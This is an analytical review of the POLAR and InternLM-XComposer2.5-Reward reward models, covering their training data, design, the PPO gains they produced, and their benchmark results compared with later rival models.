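In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University introduced POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), a different kind of reward model. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reward models try to learn absolute preferences, meaning a single standard for good answers. But many standards have an opposite that reverses the ranking, as when one user wants detail and another wants brevity. InternLM2-Reward handles this with a system prompt that names the standard. POLAR instead receives an example of the wanted answer, called the reference, and scores how closely a new answer matches it.

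Training has two stages. In the first, the team takes an opening passage and picks two language models at random from a pool of 184. The first model writes two continuations and the second writes one. The reward model is given one of the first model's continuations as a reference, and learns through the Bradley-Terry loss to score that model's other continuation above the second model's. This teaches it to recognise whether two texts come from the same model. Because nobody has to judge which text is better, the team can train on far more data than human labelling allows, about 3.6 trillion tokens for the 7B version.

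In the second stage, people rank three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During PPO, the reference for each prompt comes from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". With a plain correct sentence as the reference, POLAR-7B gives a correct rewording −1.3, a correct answer that counts the letters one by one −6.5, and a wrong answer −9.5. The model scores the counting answer above the wrong one but penalises it heavily for looking different from the reference.

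Dou and colleagues used InternLM's two larger reward models as baselines, training four chatbots with PPO on the rewards from each. The table gives the average score over 20 benchmarks.

| Chatbot | Before PPO | InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork 27B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 49.4 | 56.3 |
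| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 70.5 |

InternLM's reward models brought little or no average gain, but scores on individual tests changed a lot. Training Llama against the 7B reward model raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 23.7% to 48.6%. Its score on HumanEval, which runs the code a chatbot writes, fell from 71.3 to 54.3, and its score on FoFo, a test of following exact formats, fell from 37.0 to 30.6. InternLM2-Chat's scores from judges also rose after its own RLHF, while its IFEval scores fell. Because two separate training pipelines produced this pattern, the reward model is more likely to be part of the cause.

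Model family may matter as well. The same 7B reward model raised InternLM3's coding score from 74.4 to 78.6 but lowered Llama's and Qwen's. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that PPO works much less well when the reward model and the policy come from different families. But model family can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork's 27B model, which comes from Google's Gemma family, lowered Llama's coding score less than InternLM's models did.

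POLAR's lead over these baselines is not a like-for-like comparison, since POLAR sees a reference answer for every prompt. The researchers did try putting the reference into the prompt for the other reward models, but they did better in PPO without it, probably because they had never trained with one. A more useful check is the set of simpler 7B models that the team trained on its new human rankings and used to train InternLM3-8B:

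| Reward model | Average after PPO |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 57.8 |
| New model, no reference and no first stage | 59.7 |
| New model, with reference but no first stage | 60.8 |
| POLAR-7B, with both | 63.2 |

Of the 5.4 points between InternLM2-7B-Reward and POLAR-7B, about 1.9 come from a newer base model and newer data, 1.0 from the reference and 2.4 from the first training stage. This split comes from one chatbot and could differ for others, but the reference alone accounts for only a small part of the lead. The conventional model in the second row also beats InternLM2-Reward, using 150,000 ranked examples, about a sixteenth of the 2.4 million pairs used to train InternLM2-Reward. Simply fine-tuning InternLM3-8B on the reference answers left its average unchanged at 56.4.

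InternLM hoped its three model sizes would help researchers study scaling, but the results so far are uneven. Moving from 7B to 20B adds about three points on RewardBench, about one on RM-Bench according to that benchmark's creators, and half a point on average in the PPO experiments above. To study scaling themselves, Dou and colleagues trained five new POLAR models of between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that each doubling of size cut the error measure used in training by about 3%. However, the 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR had similar accuracy on preference tests. The larger one was clearly better only when used for PPO, where it led by 3.6 points when the chatbot was Llama.

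## How does XComposer2.5-Reward judge images and video, and how well?

The InternLM2 team had 2.4 million preference pairs to train on, but Zang and colleagues had to make many of their own because most public preference data was text, some included images, and very little included video.

### Turning ordinary training data into preference pairs

The public part of the data includes text sets for instruction following and safety, and five image sets. Among the image sets, WildVision-Battle comes from an online demo where people compared two models' answers about a picture. VLFeedback contains pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4V, and RLAIF-V pairs more faithful answers about an image with less faithful ones.

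For charts, documents, mathematics and video, the team started from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and used each question's reference answer as the chosen response. XComposer2.5, the SFT model, then wrote several answers to each question, and the worse ones became the rejected responses. GPT-4o selected the rejected responses for general questions and for images containing a lot of text. For mathematics and instruction following, the team wrote verifier functions, small programs that can check an answer against the known solution without a person or model having to judge it.

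This is an easy way to get pairs, but in those that GPT-4o judged, the chosen response always comes from the dataset and the rejected one always from XComposer2.5. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by recognising XComposer2.5's writing style instead of its mistakes. POLAR's first training stage shows that a reward model can learn to tell authors apart. The public pairs should reduce the problem because they come from many models, but the paper doesn't test for it.

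The paper doesn't give the total number of pairs either. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts it at more than 1 million, while *Rationale Matters* (2026) lists more than 200,000. Both can be true, but they suggest very different amounts of data. The new video questions come from only three datasets, which cover traffic events, surprising clips and long videos with detailed captions.

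InternLM released one portion of the training data, called MMIF, so outsiders can test it. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model on each of several datasets, including about 22,000 pairs from MMIF. The MMIF model scored 43.2% and 37.0% on two image benchmarks where guessing would score 50%. The released portion is therefore of little use on its own, though it may have helped as part of a larger mixture.

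### A simpler design than the text models

In XComposer2.5, a vision encoder turns an image or video frame into numerical features, a projector converts those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model reads them together with the text. Zang and colleagues replaced the output layer with a score head and trained only that head and the language model, keeping the encoder and projector frozen. Freezing them preserves what the model has already learned about images and saves computation, but preference training then can't correct anything the encoder misses.

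XComposer2.5-Reward averages the language model's internal states over all tokens and computes the score from that average, whereas the text models compute it from one final token. Its training uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without InternLM2-Reward's focal weighting or score penalty.

Later experiments give some support for the plain loss. The BaseReward paper tested a penalty that pulls the two scores in a pair towards zero, and results got worse as the penalty's weight increased. Its formula differs from InternLM2's, so this isn't a direct test. The paper also found that the score head matters more than its size suggests. Replacing a single linear layer with two layers separated by a nonlinear function raised overall accuracy on one benchmark from 71.2% to 76.5%.

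Sources disagree about what kind of head XComposer2.5-Reward has. The BaseReward paper describes it as linear, which would mean a few thousand parameters. But *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts about 604 million added parameters, and Zang and colleagues' description doesn't explain why there would be that many.

The team also removed pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model would not learn to treat length as quality.

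### What PPO did to the chat model

Zang and colleagues used the reward model to train XComposer2.5 with PPO, which produced XComposer2.5-Chat. They mostly used prompts for open conversation and instruction following, and added some on documents, mathematics and video to preserve the model's other skills. They tested the chat model on four benchmarks where a language model such as GPT-4o judges free-form answers. The table also includes two variations: best-of-4 sampling and a chat model trained without the length filter.

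| Version | Average tokens per answer | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XComposer2.5, before PPO | not reported | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| XComposer2.5-Chat | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| XComposer2.5-Chat, best of 4 | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |
| Chat model without the length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

The score on WildVision, which uses real users' questions about images, almost doubled. The previous best open model under 10 billion parameters had scored 67.3, and GPT-4o 89.2. Scores barely changed on nine other benchmarks, which ask for a multiple-choice letter or a few words. Five rose and four fell; the changes ranged from −1.7 to +3.1 points and averaged +0.7. PPO seems to have changed how the model writes its answers much more than its knowledge or its ability to recognize what is in a picture.

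When the team trained the reward model without the length filter, the resulting chat model wrote answers about a third longer and scored higher on all four benchmarks. Zang and colleagues reported these scores but kept the filter. They argue that the benchmarks' instructions don't penalise length and that judges such as GPT-4 tend to favour long answers, even when the extra detail makes them worse for the user.

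The experiment also casts some doubt on the original gains, because the filter removes only pairs with a large difference in length, and PPO may still have made answers longer. The paper doesn't give the average length before PPO. On WildVision, 87 extra tokens added 1.6 points. At that rate, even all 274 tokens would account for about 5 of the 37 points gained. The first extra sentences probably help more than later ones, so the true share could be larger, but length is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Length could explain more of the gain on MIA-Bench, where removing the filter added 3.0 points, nearly as much as the 3.6 that PPO had originally added.

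Best-of-4 sampling gives better evidence that the reward model's scores depend on more than length. It raised the WildVision score to 77.7 while adding only nine tokens to the average answer, and it beat the model without the filter on three of the four benchmarks.

Still, the reward model and the judges may share preferences for things other than length. GPT-4o labelled part of the reward model's training data, and it is the paper's example of a judge for these benchmarks. In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked how to make a room full of books look more professional. XComposer2.5 gave eight numbered suggestions, while XComposer2.5-Chat gave nine headed sections with bullet points. The second answer was more elaborate, which a judge might like, but it also dealt with the printer in the room, which the first had ignored. The paper doesn't include a human comparison, which would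 help separate real improvement from shared preferences.

### Finding bad training data

Zang and colleagues also ran the reward model over existing image and video training sets. They report a "strong correlation" between low scores and faulty samples, such as empty answers, invented details, or questions that don't match the picture. Their evidence is a figure showing examples, with explanations of the errors by human experts. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, no count of good samples that also scored low, and no test of a model trained on the cleaned data.

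A developer could probably use the scores to decide which samples to inspect first. Deleting every sample below a fixed score is riskier, because the team found that average scores differ between fields such as general chat, documents and reasoning. A single cut-off would remove more samples from the low-scoring fields even if they were as good as samples from the other fields.

### The lead on VL-RewardBench

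The paper's main claim to leadership comes from VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 preference pairs about images. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) divided the pairs into general questions, hallucination (answers that misdescribe the image) and reasoning. They report both overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally, and macro accuracy, which averages the three category scores. They recommend macro accuracy because the categories differ so much in size.

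The table shows the original results and those from a rerun by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Skywork-VL Reward*, the paper on a rival model from Skywork AI.

| Model | General (183 pairs) | Hallucination (749) | Reasoning (318) | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| XComposer2.5-Reward, original | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
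| XComposer2.5-Reward, Skywork's rerun | 80.3 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 68.6 |

XComposer2.5-Reward led all models on macro accuracy by 7.5 points. On overall accuracy, it tied GPT-4o and finished behind Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its higher rank on macro accuracy comes entirely from the General category, which contains 15% of the pairs but counts for a third of the macro score. In the other two categories, XComposer2.5-Reward did worse than both commercial models.

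There are so few General pairs that a difference of eight lowered the General score from 84.7 to 80.3 in the rerun, which alone lowers the macro score by about 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues' April 2026 figures, 68.55 macro and 66.16 overall, agree closely with the rerun, so 68.6 is probably a safer macro score to quote than 70.0.

Zang and colleagues attribute the General result to ties. Generative judges often give both answers the same score, whereas a model that outputs a precise number almost never does. Li and colleagues' selection of pairs for the benchmark probably contributed too. For the General and Hallucination categories, they kept only pairs that four small generative judges all got wrong, and then had people verify the labels. This makes the test especially hard for generative judges. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled pairs. A reward model of a different type,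 which had no part in the selection, may not make the same mistakes.

Shared data is another possible explanation. Both sources of the General pairs, WildVision and VLFeedback, also appear in XComposer2.5-Reward's training data, as does RLAIF-V, one of three sources for Hallucination. The team doesn't list either source of the Reasoning pairs as training data. The model scores best on General, the category with the most overlap. But a shared source doesn't mean that the training data includes the test pairs, and no published check has found that it does. Zang and colleagues don't report checking.

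The BaseReward experiments give some idea of how much a shared source might matter. A model trained only on RLAIF-V scored 92.4% on Hallucination, so training on a related source can help a lot. XComposer2.5-Reward also had RLAIF-V in its training data but scored only 62.5%. On General questions, a model trained only on text preferences from the Olmo 2 project scored 72.5%, far above GPT-4o. Much of XComposer2.5-Reward's lead over the commercial judges could therefore have come about without shared images or prompts, though the last ten points or so might depend on them.

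### Text scores

With images added, the model still judges text about as well overall, but its strengths have changed. On RewardBench, XComposer2.5-Reward scored 90.8 on Chat, 83.8 on Chat Hard, 87.8 on Safety and 90.0 on Reasoning. The paper reports an average of 88.6, but these four scores average 88.1, which is also the figure that Skywork's Wang and colleagues give. Both averages are slightly above the 87.6 of InternLM2-7B-Reward, which starts from the same family of 7B language models. The multimodal model is 14 points better on Chat Hard and 8 points worse on Chat.

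XComposer2.5-Reward averaged 68.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 67.1 for the 7B text model. It scored 8 points higher than the text model on safety but more than 15 points lower on mathematics. On the hard track, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it scored 47.4%, slightly below chance. The length filter evidently didn't remove its preference for elaborate answers, which is another reason to be careful with the PPO results.

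### Tests by other teams

XComposer2.5-Reward looks weaker on two benchmarks from February 2025 than on VL-RewardBench. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) collected 5,211 pairs in six areas and found that the best models of the time reached 72%. In the R1-Reward paper's comparison on this benchmark, XComposer2.5-Reward scored 66.6%, behind GPT-4o at 70.8%. It scored 89.9% on safety but 50.5% on code, hardly better than guessing.

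The other benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, is much smaller. XComposer2.5-Reward scored 71.18% on it, well ahead of GPT-4o at 58.23% but behind MM-RLHF-Reward, which writes a critique before giving its score and reached 82.00%. According to *MM-RLHF* (2025), the benchmark is a sample of the human-labelled dataset that the project created for training. The R1-Reward paper warns that MM-RLHF-Reward's training data closely matches the test, which limits how well the model generalises. Yi-Fan Zhang is the first author of both papers, which makes the warning more credible. On VL-RewardBench, MM-RLHF-Reward scored a macro average of only 51.0%.

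XComposer2.5-Reward was promoted partly for its ability to judge video, but the evidence for that ability is mixed. It scored 88% on the video part of MM-RLHF-RewardBench, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. The published percentages imply that this part has only 25 pairs, so the two models got 22 and 10 right. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports a broader comparison on a five-part video benchmark, where XComposer2.5-Reward had a macro score of 57.1, behind Skywork-VL Reward at 62.9. Skywork's paper describes training on text and images, with no mention of video.

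Nearly all of that gap comes from safety, where XComposer2.5-Reward scored 52.7 and Skywork's model scored 82.1. The low score is surprising given the 89.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The safety sets in XComposer2.5-Reward's training data were all text, and its few video sources weren't obviously about safety, so it may not have learned to judge safety in video.

### Overtaken, with much the same design

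Rivals passed XComposer2.5-Reward within months. All the models below have about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Released | VL-RewardBench overall | VL-RewardBench macro | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XComposer2.5-Reward | January 2025 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | May 2025 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| R1-Reward | May 2025 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| BaseReward | September 2025 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 91.8 |

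Skywork-VL Reward is also a discriminative model with a frozen vision encoder, but it starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Its team trained it on about 190,000 pairs and used GPT-4o to regenerate many weak "chosen" answers. It scored 80.0% on Hallucination, so a frozen encoder can't be the main reason XComposer2.5-Reward scored 62.5%.

Unlike XComposer2.5-Reward, R1-Reward receives both answers together, writes out its reasoning and then picks the better one. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct choices and for reasoning that matched the choice. It scored 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, more than 15 points above XComposer2.5-Reward. Sampling 15 judgements and taking the majority raised its VL-RewardBench macro score from 71.4 to 76.4, but used 15 times the compute.

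BaseReward returned to the simple design of a language model with a score head and the plain Bradley-Terry loss. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, the two-layer head and 2.8 million pairs, many of them text only. Its lead of more than ten macro points over XComposer2.5-Reward suggests that the simple design could still be improved a lot, and that the base model, head and data limited the earlier model. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

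Simple scoring has limits. BaseReward compares several types of reward model trained on the same 200,000 pairs. The simple scoring model beat the reasoning model on VL-RewardBench (75.6 to 71.4) but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench (70.0 to 76.8), mainly because of safety and code. The paper suggests that more training data in those areas would close the gap.

Researchers have kept using these benchmarks. In October 2026, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reported results on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, along with the newer MMRB2. XComposer2.5-Reward now appears mostly in other teams' results tables.

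Chen and colleagues also used XComposer2.5-Reward and six other reward models, one at a time, to choose preference pairs for training LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open chat model for images, with DPO. The pairs chosen with XComposer2.5-Reward raised the chat model's WildVision score from 54.9 to 67.9. Pairs chosen with the other six raised it to between 67.1 and 68.3, even though the seven reward models' macro scores on VL-RewardBench ranged from 44.0 to 71.8.

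So, for choosing DPO pairs, a large lead on the benchmark brought a gain of about one point. A judge's accuracy appears to matter more in best-of-N sampling. Li and colleagues had six generative judges pick the best of eight answers from a chat model to exam questions. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly (above 0.9) with how much their picks improved the chat model's answers. This matches what Malik and colleagues found for text reward models.
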